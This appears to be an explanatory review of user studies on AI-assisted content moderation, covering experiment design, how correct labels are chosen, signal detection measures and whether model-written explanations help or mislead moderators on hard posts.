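# User studies of AI-assisted content moderation: measuring accuracy, trust and reliance on explanations

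## What moderators decide and how an experiment on AI help is built

Content moderation means deciding whether a post breaks a platform's rules and what to do about it. On large platforms, people and software share the work. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, define it as screening by human reviewers and AI classifiers together. A classifier is a program that gives each post a label or a score, such as an 82% chance of being hate speech. When the software passes a post to a person, it can include its prediction and a reason for it, such as highlighted offending words or a sentence about the rule the post seems to break. Researchers run experiments to test whether any of this information leads the person to a better decision. Some experiments use professional moderators, and others use crowd workers, who do small paid tasks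 online and cost less.

### From flag to decision

A post usually reaches a moderator because a classifier flagged it or a user reported it. The moderator compares it with the platform's written policy, then leaves it up unchanged, adds a warning label, restricts who can see it, ranks it lower in people's feeds or removes it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give the affected user a "statement of reasons" for each restriction. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) explains that the statement must record what the platform did, on what grounds, and whether automation helped find the post or decide what to do with it. Experiments often reduce the moderator's options to a yes-or-no judgment of whether the post violates the policy.

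*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes a common division of labour. Platforms automatically remove posts that the classifier flags with high confidence, without prior human review. Trained reviewers handle other suspected violations, including those that users report, and hear appeals. Tonneau and colleagues study triage, in which the classifier only ranks posts by score and reviewers work down the list as far as staffing allows. Triage suits a classifier that separates violations from acceptable posts poorly but still ranks most of the likely violations near the top.

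The share of moderation that software now completes alone varies by platform and by which of the platform's reports one reads. At TikTok the share is high. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the 630 million statements of reasons that eight large platforms filed in the second half of 2025, and found that TikTok had marked 91% of its own as fully automated. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* cites a similar figure from the company's own disclosure, in which automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content before any person reviewed it. TikTok's moderation staff has shrunk significantly since 2024, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *TikTok continues to add users in EU*.

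The other platforms' figures are harder to use. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual, but it made many of them almost instantly, which seems too fast for a person to have read the post. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, yet their periodic transparency reports describe extensive automation. Even with better reporting, these percentages would not give the share of all reviewing that people still do, because a platform files a statement only when it acts against a post or an account. The database has no record of posts that a moderator reviewed and left up.

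Meta has been more explicit about which work it wants to give to AI. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years more advanced AI systems would take on repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as scams and drug sales. It also said it would rely less on outside vendors. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review for certain formats by the end of the year. The 90% refers to workload, although Hutchinson's title applies it to staff.

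People still handle some cases. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, reports to law enforcement, and the most complex and nuanced cases. Appeals alone are numerous, and platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta uses language models to take posts out of the review queue when it is sure they are harmless, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

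*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises Guardian interviews in which Meta employees said that some teams are down to two-thirds or half of their former size and that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be accurate, because average accuracy across all posts can improve while accuracy on nuanced posts gets worse.

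Many obvious violations and some obviously harmless posts never reach a moderator. A study that draws posts at random from a platform therefore tests people on a different job from the moderator's, and probably an easier one.

### The forms that AI help can take

Suppose someone writes in a town's online forum, "Typical Northfielders, too lazy to sort their own recycling." Northfield is the next town over, and the forum bans insults based on where people come from. A classifier predicts that the post breaks this rule, but a sensible person could decide either way. The table lists seven things an experimenter might show next to the post.

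| Form of help | What the participant sees |
|---|---|
| Prediction alone | "Likely violation (82%)" |
| Highlighted words | The post, with "Northfielders" and "lazy" in yellow |
| Policy rule | "Do not insult people because of where they come from." |
| Tagged spans | "Northfielders" tagged as *target*; "too lazy to sort their own recycling" tagged as *insult* |
| Written reason | "The post calls people from Northfield lazy, as if this were true of the whole town." |
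| Counterfactual | "With 'housemates' in place of 'Northfielders', the prediction changes to no violation." |
| Arguments for and against | For: "It insults people by their town." Against: "It is a grumble about recycling, in the usual teasing between neighbours." |

This research loosely defines an explanation as anything that shows why a post may or may not break the rules, so everything below the top row counts as one. Highlighting, which researchers also call a rationale, marks words in the post but leaves the participant to work out what is wrong with them. The policy rule names the offence but is the same for every post that breaks it, so Calabrese and colleagues call it a generic explanation. Tagged spans link the words to the parts of the rule, and they call these structured explanations.

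Large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, made written reasons easy to produce. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) gave one of these models the rules of a Reddit community and prompted it to return, for each comment, a yes-or-no verdict, the rules that the comment broke, a score from 1 to 5 for how badly it broke them, and an explanation. Having all of this is convenient for a moderator, but a participant in an experiment who sees it gets several kinds of help at once, and if decisions improve, the experimenter can't tell which part was responsible. A model can also write a fluent reason that has little to do with the computation that produced its verdict.

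A counterfactual is the smallest edit that flips the prediction. In the example, it shows that the prediction depends on the mention of a group of people, but the participant still has to judge whether it should. Unlike the other explanations, arguments for and against need not favour any verdict. Highlighted words or a quoted rule reveal the verdict even when the screen shows no label, because a participant can guess that software does not mark up posts it classifies as harmless.

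The explanation in an experiment need not come from a model. Many researchers prefer a *gold explanation*, one that people have written or checked and that the study treats as correct. Calabrese and colleagues used gold explanations because the best published model for producing tagged spans was wrong about half the time, and they wanted to learn what good explanations do for moderators. That choice is reasonable, but such an experiment tests a format of explanation, and a platform whose model writes worse explanations cannot count on the same effect.

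### The basic experiment

The study by Calabrese and colleagues is a good example because it has all the usual parts and its participants were 25 professional moderators from Snapchat.

An experimenter begins by choosing posts. Calabrese and colleagues drew 2,400 from PLEAD, a public collection of hateful and harmless posts, and split them into three blocks of 800. Since moderators mostly see posts that are already under suspicion, 80% of the posts in each condition were hateful and came with a correct explanation. To imitate a model that makes mistakes, the researchers also included 10% harmless posts that the AI had supposedly flagged and 10% hateful posts with a wrong explanation. Without such mistakes, researchers cannot learn how people respond to them. With this mix, a participant who called every post a violation would be right 90% of the time.

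Each post then needs a reference label, which is the answer the researchers will use to score the participants. In this case, the labels came with the collection.

The experiment compares versions of the task, called conditions. Here there were three: the post alone, the post with the policy rule, and the post with tagged spans. Researchers must randomly assign moderators to conditions, or randomize the order in which each moderator works through them. If moderators could choose, the keen and quick ones might all pick the version with AI help, and the researchers would wrongly attribute their speed to the AI.

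During the task, the software records each decision and how long it took. The Snapchat moderators saw one post per page, and the system logged when the post appeared and when they moved on. Their instructions told them to judge the post, not the explanation, and warned them that they were being timed. One moderator had already tested the interface on a pilot batch of 100 posts. Afterwards, all 25 moderators answered a short survey about which version they preferred and whether they had looked at the explanations. In other studies, participants give ratings after each post or each block, typically on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

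### Different people or the same people

In a *between-subject* design, each participant works under only one condition, and researchers compare the groups. Experience in one condition therefore can't affect a participant's behaviour in another, and participants are less likely to guess what the experiment is about. However, the groups may differ by chance. Imagine 24 moderators, of whom half take 10 seconds a post and half take 30, and an AI tool that has no effect on anyone. If they are randomly split into two groups of twelve, there is about a 22% chance that one group gets at least eight of the slow moderators. The groups' average times then differ by 6.7 seconds or more, which a careless reader would mistake for an effect of the tool. Larger groups reduce this problem but cost more, which is one reason between-subject studies so often use crowd workers.

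A *within-subject* design puts every participant through every condition and compares each person with themselves. A moderator who is slow in every condition therefore doesn't skew the comparison between conditions. Calabrese and colleagues, who had only 25 professionals, chose this design.

When the same participants work both with and without AI help, the order of the conditions can affect the results. People get faster with practice and then tire. Participants who have spent an hour with tagged spans may also have learned what the policy counts as an insult, and will keep using that knowledge when the tags disappear. That improves their results without help and makes the benefit of the tags look smaller. Participants would remember a post they had already seen, so each condition needs different posts, and one batch may be easier than another.

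The standard remedy is to rotate both the order of the conditions and the posts used in each. In the Snapchat study, each of the three conditions came first for eight or nine of the moderators, and each block of 800 posts was used in each condition a third of the time. Rotation spreads order effects evenly over the conditions but does not remove them, and it works poorly when carry-over runs in only one direction, as in the example of the tags. Calabrese and colleagues suspected that their moderators needed some time to adjust in whichever condition came first, since the slang and topics differed from those in their daily work.

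The choice of design also limits what the ratings can show. Participants who have seen only highlighted words can say whether those were useful, but they need to have worked with several forms of explanation to say which one they prefer.

### Four questions about one decision

The recycling post's reference label could be "no violation", which would mean the classifier was wrong. A participant might then see the prediction and the yellow words, and click "violation".

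The participant's decision was wrong according to the reference label. It matched the AI's prediction, which many studies count as reliance, though she might have made the same decision without the AI. Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually have to ask about it in a questionnaire. She may think the system is unreliable in general and still have agreed with it this once. Participants rate the helpfulness of the explanation themselves, and she may give it top marks because the words highlighted in yellow saved her a second reading, even though they led her to the wrong answer.

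## What counts as a correct moderation decision

The reference label for the recycling post could come from the forum's owner applying the written rule, residents voting, the researchers agreeing among themselves, or a lawyer looking for a similar court case. Experimenters have used all four kinds of source. They measure a participant's accuracy as the share of decisions that match the label from the source they chose.

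### Where reference labels come from

The standard closest to a moderator's job is a written policy applied by people who know it well. An accurate decision is then the one that the platform's rules require. Calabrese and colleagues took this view and assumed that the policy gives every post one right answer. However, their labels came from crowd workers, while platforms treat the decisions of professional moderators as the truth, a limitation that the paper acknowledges. Without AI help, the highest-scoring moderator in the study matched the labels on 92% of posts and the lowest-scoring on 73%. One cannot tell from the accuracy figure whether the lowest scorer was careless or correctly applied Snapchat's policy to posts that the crowd had mislabeled.

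When the correct label is the majority view of a crowd, participants count as accurate if they agree with that majority. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 collections of posts labelled by annotators and found that 48 settle disagreements by simple majority, 27 bring in extra annotators, and eight hold meetings. They point out that majority voting assumes that a true answer exists and is worth having, and that consensus reveals it. Consensus may not reveal it if the outvoted annotators are the only ones who recognise a coded insult, so the makeup of the crowd matters. This problem does not arise when participants are asked to predict the crowd's opinion itself, as in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020), where they predicted a post's "consensus toxicity".

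Some researchers use their own agreement as the standard for a correct decision. Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BiasX*, asked 454 crowd workers to judge 30 posts from a public collection. For the 20 hard posts, they threw out examples they considered mislabelled and kept those that at least two of them thought hard but possible to label unambiguously. This gives clean labels but leaves out posts that moderators might argue over. Accuracy here means agreeing with the research team. More liberal participants scored higher than more conservative ones, which could mean that they were better at spotting prejudice or that they shared the researchers' idea of it. The researchers also scored letting a post through with a warning as "not toxic", so participants who did this with a subtly toxic post were marked wrong.

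Court rulings carry more authority than any of these. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied 450 people in Germany who acted as users reporting illegal posts. The researchers used ChatGPT to turn German court cases into fictional posts, and two of them checked the results. Participants were accurate if they picked the right legal provision, so reporting incitement to hatred as incitement to crime counted as an error, even though the participant had correctly seen that the post was illegal. No court ruled on the rewritten posts, so the reliability of the labels depends on the quality of the rewriting. The researchers also excluded some participants for reporting harmless posts, which hides one of the two mistakes that a reporting tool can cause.

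Lawyers do not always agree on which posts break the law. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020), German prosecutors judged 156 invented posts, because real ones would have obliged them to open investigations. The prosecutors agreed closely on which posts were punishable, while laypeople working from the text of the statute agreed very little. But in *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three experts reviewed 100 hateful posts and disagreed about which could lead to a prosecution, partly because they distinguished hate speech from defamation differently.

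### One policy or many opinions

The choice of source depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims. Annotators doing *prescriptive* labelling apply one policy and set their own opinions aside, while in *descriptive* labelling they give their own opinions and the researchers record the differences.

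Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and gave each group the same 200 tweets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Annotators who were asked a descriptive question, whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful, reached 0.20. Those who were asked a prescriptive question, whether a tweet was hateful under detailed guidelines, reached 0.78. The third group was also asked a prescriptive question but received only a short definition of hate speech. It reached 0.15, apparently because these annotators fell back on their own views. Many experiments give crowd workers little more than a short definition, so their participants may be answering a descriptive question when the researchers believe they asked a prescriptive one.

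The case for prescriptive labelling is that a platform has to make one decision about each post and wants its moderators to be consistent. Disagreement then means that an annotator made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, and either can be fixed. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them. But good guidelines are hard to write. A version of Facebook's that leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages, and even long guidelines leave some posts to personal judgment. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each post, so that others can check the reasoning as well as the label.

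Descriptive labelling is better for learning what different people find hateful and whether a platform's users would accept a decision. A prescriptive label can hide a minority's view by applying a rule that the minority had no part in writing. However, descriptive labelling needs dozens or hundreds of annotators to give a fair picture of opinion on a single post. One project that Röttger and colleagues cite collected ratings from 641 people but covered only 15 posts. It is also difficult to tell a sincere minority opinion from a careless click.

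Prescriptive labels are better for scoring moderators, because moderators are supposed to apply a policy, but the wording of the question still affects the labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) had people label 2,000 forum comments. Some said whether a comment had features that a rule prohibited, without seeing the rule. Others saw the rule and said whether the comment broke it. The two methods should have given the same result, because the rule banned any comment with one of the features, but people found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The gap was under 8 percentage points for comments and between 15 and 20 points for the photographs of meals and dogs that the researchers also tested. If an experimenter builds reference labels from a checklist of features and then asks participants whether a post breaks the rule, the participants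 will look too lenient.

### How often moderators disagree

Volunteers moderate Reddit's communities, called subreddits, some of which publish a log of every removal and approval. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) uses five years of these logs from 24 subreddits, most of them political or controversial, ending with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The logs contain 4.3 million actions on 3.7 million comments, by 783 people and 67 bots. A case counts as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions. The last action serves as the reference label.

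Disputed cases account for 13.5% of the actions, which Alipour and colleagues describe as one case in seven. The share of comments that were disputed must be smaller, at most about 8%, because every disputed case involves at least two actions.

In many of the disputes, a person was correcting crude software. One filter, set up to enforce a ban on transgender topics, removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren". In 87% of the disputed cases a bot acted first and a person last, and in only 8% did a person act both first and last. But Alipour and colleagues also report that 54% of the disputed actions came from cases without any bot. Both figures can be right only if people acted more than 25 times on the average human-only case. That seems unlikely, so it is unclear how often people disagreed with one another.

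The researchers then tested six language models, none newer than 2025, on a sample of 24,000 cases. For each case, the model received the subreddit's description and rules and one comment, which it had to approve or remove. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on removals and on approvals. Flipping a coin would score about 0.5 if removals and approvals were equally common.

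| Type of case | Range of scores across the six models |
|---|---|
| People only, undisputed | 0.58–0.61 |
| Disputed, with a bot involved | 0.56–0.60 |
| Disputed among people only | 0.39–0.52 |

Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputed cases are inherently harder and that more capable models may not help. The table supports the claim that these cases are harder. To test whether the difficulty is inherent, they trained an older text classifier, RoBERTa, and measured how much the words of a comment improved its guess at the final label. A stronger model might find more in the same words. The low scores on undisputed cases also suggest that the task left out relevant information. The models saw a single comment, while moderators could read the thread around it and often removed or restored a whole thread at once, so a comment's text gives little clue to a decision made about its thread.

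The last action is a convenient label, and it is the decision that stood. Moderators who reversed another person's decision had on average 51 more days of moderating experience than that person, which Alipour and colleagues interpret as experts correcting novices. But that is a small difference among people who may have moderated for years, so it is weak evidence that the last decision was better.

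### Whether a disputed post has a right answer

Some disputed posts clearly have a correct decision. Anyone who read the comment containing "entrenched" could see that it was not about a transgender topic. In other cases, the moderators would agree if they knew one more fact, such as whether the author belongs to the group that the post mocks.

With the recycling post, by contrast, two moderators could know everything about the author, the two towns and the rule, and still disagree about whether teasing between neighbours counts as an insult, because the rule is unclear on this point. Until the forum's owner clarifies it, neither moderator is making a mistake. Someone still has to make the final call, which the platform can treat as correct, and experimenters can reasonably use that call to measure consistency. But a participant who disagrees with it has only failed to guess what someone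 else would decide, and an experimenter should not count that as the same failure as misreading a clear rule.

Nine of the collections in the survey by Wang and colleagues discard posts on which annotators disagree. This makes accuracy simpler to interpret, but it leaves an easier set of posts to judge. It would be better to keep the disputed posts and report results on them separately, with a different kind of score. *Hate Speech According to the Law* grades each post by how many of three experts would call it prosecutable. An experimenter could use grades like these to test whether an explanation makes participants overconfident about posts that divide the experts.

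Studies can also score participants' reasoning. Sekwenz and colleagues had two trained coders rate each participant's written reasons from 1 to 5 for qualities such as depth and coverage of the legal elements. They also graded wrong answers by how far the chosen provision was from the right one. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) doesn't define right answers. It uses posts that people had strongly disagreed about and compares how legitimate people find decisions by contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of users. Agreement among participants is easy to measure, but it's a poor substitute for accuracy in a study of explanations, since a persuasive explanation can lead everyone to the same mistake.

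### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Even with perfect labels, accuracy combines two kinds of error. Participants make a *false positive* error when they judge a harmless post to be a violation, and a *false negative* error when they judge a violation to be harmless. How much each contributes depends on the mix of posts in the study.

Suppose an explanation raises the share of violations that participants detect from 60% to 70%, but also raises the share of harmless posts that they mistake for violations from 5% to 10%. The table shows their accuracy on three mixes of posts. The first is the mix used in the Snapchat study.

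| Violations among the posts | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63.5% | 72% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 80% |
| 10% | 91.5% | 88% |

Participants behave identically in all three rows, yet the explanation seems to help in two and harm in the other. In 1,000 posts with 10% violations, the explanation leads participants to catch 10 more of the 100 violations, but also to misjudge 45 more of the 900 harmless posts as violations. With these error rates, accuracy improves only if more than a third of the posts are violations. A platform might still want the explanation if it considers a missed violation more than 4.5 times as bad as a wrongful removal.

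Violations make up far less than 10% of posts on a whole platform. Tonneau and colleagues had annotators apply Twitter's policy to 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Someone who called every tweet harmless would be 99.7% accurate. The share of violations is higher among the flagged and reported posts that moderators see, but it varies between review queues. A study should therefore report both the false positive and false negative rates, so that readers can calculate the accuracy for any share of violations.

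### Sensitivity and threshold

In the example, participants caught more violations but also flagged more harmless posts. The explanation may have changed how well they could tell the two apart, or it may only have made them more willing to say "violation". Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these possibilities. It assumes that each post gives the participant some amount of evidence of a violation, and that the participant says "violation" whenever the evidence passes a certain level. Violations give more evidence on average, but some harmless posts give more than some violations do.

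*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average violation and the average harmless post. The *threshold*, c, is how far the participant's cut-off lies from the midpoint between those averages:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)] / 2

The hit rate is the share of violations that the participant detects. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A positive c means the participant needs a lot of evidence before calling a post a violation.

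| | z(hit rate) | z(false positive rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 0.253 | −1.645 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| With explanation | 0.524 | −1.282 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

The explanation made participants more willing to say "violation" but no better at recognising one. Their threshold for saying it fell by almost half, while their sensitivity hardly changed. If only the threshold had changed, participants with a 10% false positive rate would have detected 73% of the violations, slightly more than the 70% they did detect.

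These formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for violations and harmless posts. They also don't work if a participant's hit rate or false positive rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, so researchers have to adjust such rates slightly first.

The change in threshold also explains why accuracy rose on one mix of posts and fell on another. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold is the natural logarithm of the ratio of harmless posts to violations, divided by d′. With a d′ of 1.90, that is 0 for the study set, where half the posts are violations, and about 1.16 for the stream, where 10% are. The explanation lowered participants' threshold from 0.70 to 0.38, which is closer to the best setting for the study set but further from the best setting for the stream.

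## What makes a case hard, and whether explanations help there

If explanations improve moderators' decisions at all, they should do so on hard posts, since moderators hardly need help with obvious ones. But researchers use "hard" in at least three senses: a classifier gets the post wrong, people get it wrong, or experts disagree about the answer. An explanation can remove only some of these difficulties.

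### Three meanings of "hard"

| Post | Automated system | Most people | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fellow europoor here", in a comment about body fat | Wrong | Right | Agree that it is harmless |
| "Great night with the lads. 88!" | Right | Wrong | Agree that it is a violation |
| "Typical Northfielders, too lazy to sort their own recycling." | No settled answer to score against | No settled answer to score against | Disagree |

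The "europoor" comment comes from the Reddit logs that Alipour and colleagues studied. A filter for racist words removed it, although the author was joking at their own expense. The "88" post is invented. Neo-Nazis use the number as a code for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. A word list that includes the code would catch the post, but a moderator who doesn't know the code would think it just describes a pleasant evening out. In the last post, the recycling example, the rule itself is unclear.

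A one-line note explaining what 88 means would correct nearly everyone who missed it. The "europoor" comment needs no explanation, and the filter could only offer the matched word, which supports the wrong decision. Better systems have the same problem. When a model misreads a post, its explanation will usually reflect the same misreading, so its explanations are least reliable on the posts that are hard for it. An explanation can persuade moderators to make the same decision on the recycling post, but it can't make their decisions more correct until someone clarifies the rule.

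### Whether people and models struggle with the same cases

If people and models found the same posts hard, an experimenter could use a classifier to pick hard posts without testing people first. The Reddit logs give some reason to doubt that they do. Alipour and colleagues found that a comment's words predicted the final decision better when a person had reversed a bot than when people alone had handled an undisputed case. The words were least predictive when people disagreed with each other. So a crude filter's mistakes were mostly easy cases for anything that could read the whole comment.

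In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) compared 1,854 Americans with six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each participant saw 15 pairs of synthetic posts, next to a hate speech policy modelled on X's, and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break it. The models judged the same pairs. Davidson set the difficulty in advance through the slurs in the posts. Pairs were easier when only one post contained a racist slur, and harder when both contained the same slur, because the choice then had to depend on something else, such as the topic or the replies.

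People took 31% longer when the slurs were the same, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. Across the 28 combinations of slurs, average human time and average reasoning length correlated at 0.85 to 0.93. For single decisions, the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19. One person's time on one pair depends on much besides the posts, including how fast that person reads, and averaging removes most of this noise. A model's reasoning length is therefore good evidence of which kinds of post people find hard, but poor evidence about any particular post.

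Davidson measured effort rather than error because his task had no correct answers. When the slurs differed most in offensiveness, the models picked the same post as the person 84% to 97% of the time. On the 20% of pairs that a model reasoned about longest, they agreed only 51% to 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. These pairs are more like the recycling post than the coded 88.

Research outside moderation gives mixed evidence on whether difficulty lies in the texts themselves. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 language models and three human coders the same political texts and written instructions. The coders were the researchers themselves, doctoral students in political science with no training or practice in these tasks. In the seven tasks on which the coders were more consistent, the models' agreement with one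 coder was about 0.89 where the other two agreed and 0.66 where those two split. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, the coders' agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so much of the apparent difficulty in those texts came from the instructions.

In contrast, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, found only a loose relation between human disagreement and several measures of how difficult a text was for 29 models, and the relation did not run steadily in one direction. Their models were far smaller than the best of Nakamura's, and their texts tested logical inference and sentiment, so the two results may not conflict. But experimenters have often used small classifiers to pick hard posts, so this less encouraging result is the more relevant one.

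Disagreement between two models is also an unreliable guide to which cases are hard. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares two models that applied the policy of the social network Bluesky, and two of the researchers reviewed the cases where the models differed. When one model chose "sexual" and the other "porn", the reviewers preferred the same model's decision 89% of the time, so most of these disagreements were plain mistakes by the other model. When the choice was between "rude" and "safe", the reviewers agreed with each other on the better decision in only 40% of cases. An experimenter who grouped both kinds of disagreement as "hard posts" would be mixing posts that have a right answer with posts that may not have one.

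### Whether hard cases are harder to explain

Before anyone tested explanations on hard moderation posts, Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022), in *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, studied the quality of the explanations. They used puzzles in which the reader fills a blank with one of two words, and ranked the puzzles by how confident a classifier had been in the right answer during training. Crowd workers explained the 500 easiest and 500 hardest, and GPT-3, then a leading language model, generated explanations for 100 of each. Both were given the right answer and only had to justify it.

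On easy puzzles, GPT-3's explanations supported the answer about as well as the human ones. On hard puzzles, judges found the human explanation more supportive in over 46% of comparisons, and GPT-3's win rate was 40 percentage points lower. In one puzzle, Helen wonders how a ball broke a window, because the *blank* was hard. The answer is "window", since it would not be surprising for a ball to break a soft window. GPT-3 wrote that a hard thing tends to break a softer thing it hits, which supports the answer "ball". People also struggled with hard puzzles, and only about two-thirds of their explanations for them also applied to similar cases.

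GPT-3's explanations were as grammatical as the human ones on both easy and hard puzzles, so a reader could not have spotted the bad ones from the quality of the writing. GPT-3 is long out of date and the puzzles were not moderation decisions, but a moderator who receives a fluent explanation for a wrong verdict has the same problem.

### The BiasX experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested whether written explanations help people with subtle prejudice. They suspected that moderators take shortcuts, such as treating swear words as a sign of toxicity and polite wording as a sign of its absence, and that a sentence about what a post implies would interrupt the habit. Their 30 posts, which every participant judged, came in three groups of ten:

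- *Easy* posts, either openly hateful or plainly harmless.
- *Hard toxic* posts, which express a stereotype without hateful words. One tells a woman to let "one of the boys" carry something because it is too heavy for her.
- *Hard non-toxic* posts, which look aggressive but attack no group. One is a furious, swearing complaint about rain.

Automated detectors still often give high hate scores to posts that are offensive but not hateful, like the rant about rain. Tonneau and colleagues found that, on average, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% by hate score were of this kind.

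To find hard posts, Zhang and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier, collected the posts where its prediction differed from the label, and filtered these by hand. The resulting posts are hard for a classifier, probably hard for people, and clear in the researchers' view. The filter was meant to exclude posts on which experts disagree, like the recycling post, but it may have missed some. For example, one of the hard posts labelled non-toxic is a pun about Jesus and a nail gun, and some moderators would surely dispute that label.

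The researchers recruited 454 participants through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to one of four conditions. The first group saw no explanation. The second saw only the name of the group that the post supposedly targeted. The third saw that name and a sentence written by GPT-3.5, such as "Implies women are physically weak". For a post that GPT-3.5 considered harmless, the sentence said why. The fourth saw explanations in the same format, written by two of the researchers. The paper calls these explanations expert-written, and all of them were correct by the study's labels.

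Participants chose among four labels: *Allow* for posts without prejudice, *Lenient* for unprejudiced posts that are angry or profane, *Moderate* for prejudiced posts, and *Block* for hate speech and calls to violence. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the exact label.

| Condition | Easy | Hard toxic | Hard non-toxic | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85.4 | 44.1 | 56.0 | 61.8 |
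| Targeted group only | 81.5 | 45.9 | 57.7 | 61.7 |
| Model explanation | 85.1 | 46.5 | 53.9 | 61.8 |
| Expert explanation | 84.4 | 51.3 | 63.7 | 66.5 |

Expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on hard toxic posts and 7.7 on hard non-toxic posts, but had no effect on easy posts. Model explanations did not change overall accuracy. They raised it by 2.4 points on hard toxic posts and lowered it by 2.1 on hard non-toxic posts. The paper's abstract reports the gain but not the loss.

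The 2.4-point gain is also too small to rely on. If the participants were spread evenly over the conditions, each group made about 1,100 decisions on the hard toxic posts. Even treating these decisions as independent, which overstates the certainty, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −1.7 to 6.5 points. The same calculation for expert explanations gives 3.1 to 11.3 points, so that gain is probably real for these posts, but ten posts are a small basis for claims about others.

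### Two ways of scoring the same decisions

A reader who compares the paper's abstract with its table of results may conclude that model explanations did harm. In the table, accuracy on hard toxic posts is 56.4% with model explanations and 64.1% with expert ones. Subtracting the abstract's 7.2-point gain from 64.1% gives 56.9%, which seems to be the accuracy without any explanation and is slightly higher than the accuracy with model explanations.

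This subtraction mixes two scoring methods. The gains of 2.4 and 7.2 points are in four-way accuracy, which requires the exact label. The 56.4% and 64.1% are two-way accuracy, which only requires participants to correctly classify a post as non-toxic (Allow or Lenient) or toxic (Moderate or Block). Four-way accuracy on hard toxic posts was 44.1% without explanations, 46.5% with the model's and 51.3% with the experts', so the abstract is consistent with the data.

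| Posts | Model explanations that were correct | Two-way accuracy with model explanations | Two-way accuracy with expert explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Hard toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Hard non-toxic | 90% | 77.7% | 80.1% |

The paper gives no two-way figures (toxic or not toxic) for participants without explanations. Readers therefore can't tell from the published results whether either kind of explanation helped people decide if a post was toxic at all, which is the question that matters most to a platform.

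Participants judged more than a third of the hard toxic posts non-toxic even when every one came with a correct explanation. They may have ignored the explanations, or they may have understood the stereotype but thought it too mild to act on, which would mean they disagreed with the researchers about the threshold for toxicity. Members of the team that settled the labels also wrote the expert explanations, so the gain from those explanations partly measures how well the researchers could persuade participants to adopt their view.

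### One explanation that helped and one that misled

Zhang and colleagues give results for two of the hard toxic posts. One claims that a trans woman is still a man underneath her clothes and makeup. Without an explanation, 39.7% of participants flagged it. With the model's explanation, which identified the attack on trans people's gender, 60.2% flagged it, and with the expert explanation, 58.1% did. When participants were given only the name of the targeted group, 54.5% flagged it, so most of the improvement on this post did not require a sentence of reasoning.

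The other post describes Alabama as the place "where eharmony and ancestry are the same website". One is a dating site and the other traces family trees, so the joke is that people in Alabama marry their relatives. GPT-3.5's explanation missed this. It listed no targeted group and described the post as a joke about two unrelated websites. Only 39.8% of the participants who saw this explanation flagged the post, compared with 55.4% of those who saw none. The correct, expert explanation raised the figure to 60.0%. The wrong explanation therefore lowered flagging by 15.6 percentage points, more than three times the 4.6 points that the correct one added.

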